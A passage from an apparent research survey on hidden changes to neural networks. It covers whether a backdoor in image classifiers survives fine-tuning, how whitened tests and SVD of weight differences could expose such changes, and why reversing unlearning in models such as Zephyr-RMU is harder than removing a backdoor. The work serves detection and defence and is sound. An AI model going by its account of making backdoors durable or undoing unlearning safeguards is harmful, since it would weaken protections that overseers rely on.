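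Choudhary and colleagues tested this combination on their backdoor for trained image classifiers. Their proof that the backdoor is undetectable relies on sparse PCA. In their experiment, the owner fine-tuned the fully connected layers, which contained the backdoor, for 20 epochs on a few hundred clean images. The table gives the average attack success rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Road signs |
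|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5% → over 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.6% → over 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Neither the type of network nor the dataset alone explains the pattern. The small convolutional network kept its backdoor almost intact on CIFAR-10 but lost nearly all of it on road signs. Fine-tuning used only 390 to 730 images, so these were fairly weak attempts at removal, and more data might have worked better.

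An owner who judged fine-tuning by ordinary accuracy could wrongly conclude that it had removed the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one epoch of fine-tuning raised the small network's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the clean original's 80.2%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

This backdoor's design resembles a change in a low-variance direction. Its signal travels along a secret direction in which clean activations are supposed to have a very small component, so fine-tuning on clean images should have little to correct. A triggered image's activations have to move much further along that direction, so a whitened test might flag the image. Choudhary and colleagues did not try such a test, and their theorem does not rule out detection by one.

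Of these cases, this one comes closest to being hard both to find and to undo, but the evidence for the two difficulties applies to different models. In the models whose hidden changes survived fine-tuning, the signals were too strong for the theorem to apply, and the SVD of the weight difference would probably reveal them. Models that met the theorem's conditions would have much weaker signals, and nobody has shown that these would survive fine-tuning.

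### How finding a change helps to undo it

Some changes are hard to undo only until someone locates them. Fine-tuning may take thousands of steps to wear down a backdoor that an owner could disable at once by deleting the right neurons. LUNAR, an unlearning method, edits a single weight matrix along almost a single direction. Its edit is easy to find and undo, because the SVD of the weight difference exposes that direction and suppressing it restores much of the missing knowledge.

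Triggered inputs help with both finding and undoing a hidden change. In the running example, fine-tuning on clean inputs takes 40,000 steps to undo 90% of a change along the low-variance direction. Suppose the owner finds some triggered inputs, labels them correctly and mixes them into the training data. If they make up 5% of the data, the variance along that direction rises to 5.0, the same increase that a whitened test detects, and the recovery formula predicts that 2,000 steps will be enough. If they make up half the data, the variance rises to 25.25 and the prediction falls to about 400 steps. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that a layer responds linearly, but they show how much a backdoor's durability can depend on keeping the trigger secret.

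Knowing the clean covariance may also help remove a hidden change. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all directions, and the highest-variance direction limits that rate. With a variance of 100 in that direction, a rate above 0.01 makes training unstable. At a rate of 0.01, each step corrects only 0.5% of a change along the low-variance direction. An optimiser that divided each correction by the variance along its direction, as a whitened test divides the signal, would undo changes in both directions equally fast.

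Some existing optimisers approximate this kind of correction by estimating how sharply the loss curves. Rosati and colleagues report that these optimisers easily overcame earlier defences against fine-tuning but did not overcome spectral deformation. Their main comparison covered ten earlier defences but did not include MCU, the unlearning method that avoids top-variance directions. Rescaling would also magnify noise in the gradient, so it might not help if, as Xiao and colleagues argue, gradients from different texts cancel along low-variance directions. It also would not help an owner remove a triggered change if they have only clean inputs, on which the change has no effect.

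Finding the right direction is also less useful when the change has removed something from the model. A backdoor can be disabled by deleting what was added, but reversing unlearning requires restoring knowledge that may no longer be there. This may be why suppressing the directions that WeightWatch flagged restored most of Zephyr-RMU's lost biology score but did not repair the Harry Potter model. It may also be why knowing RepSelect's directions did not help a simulated attacker.
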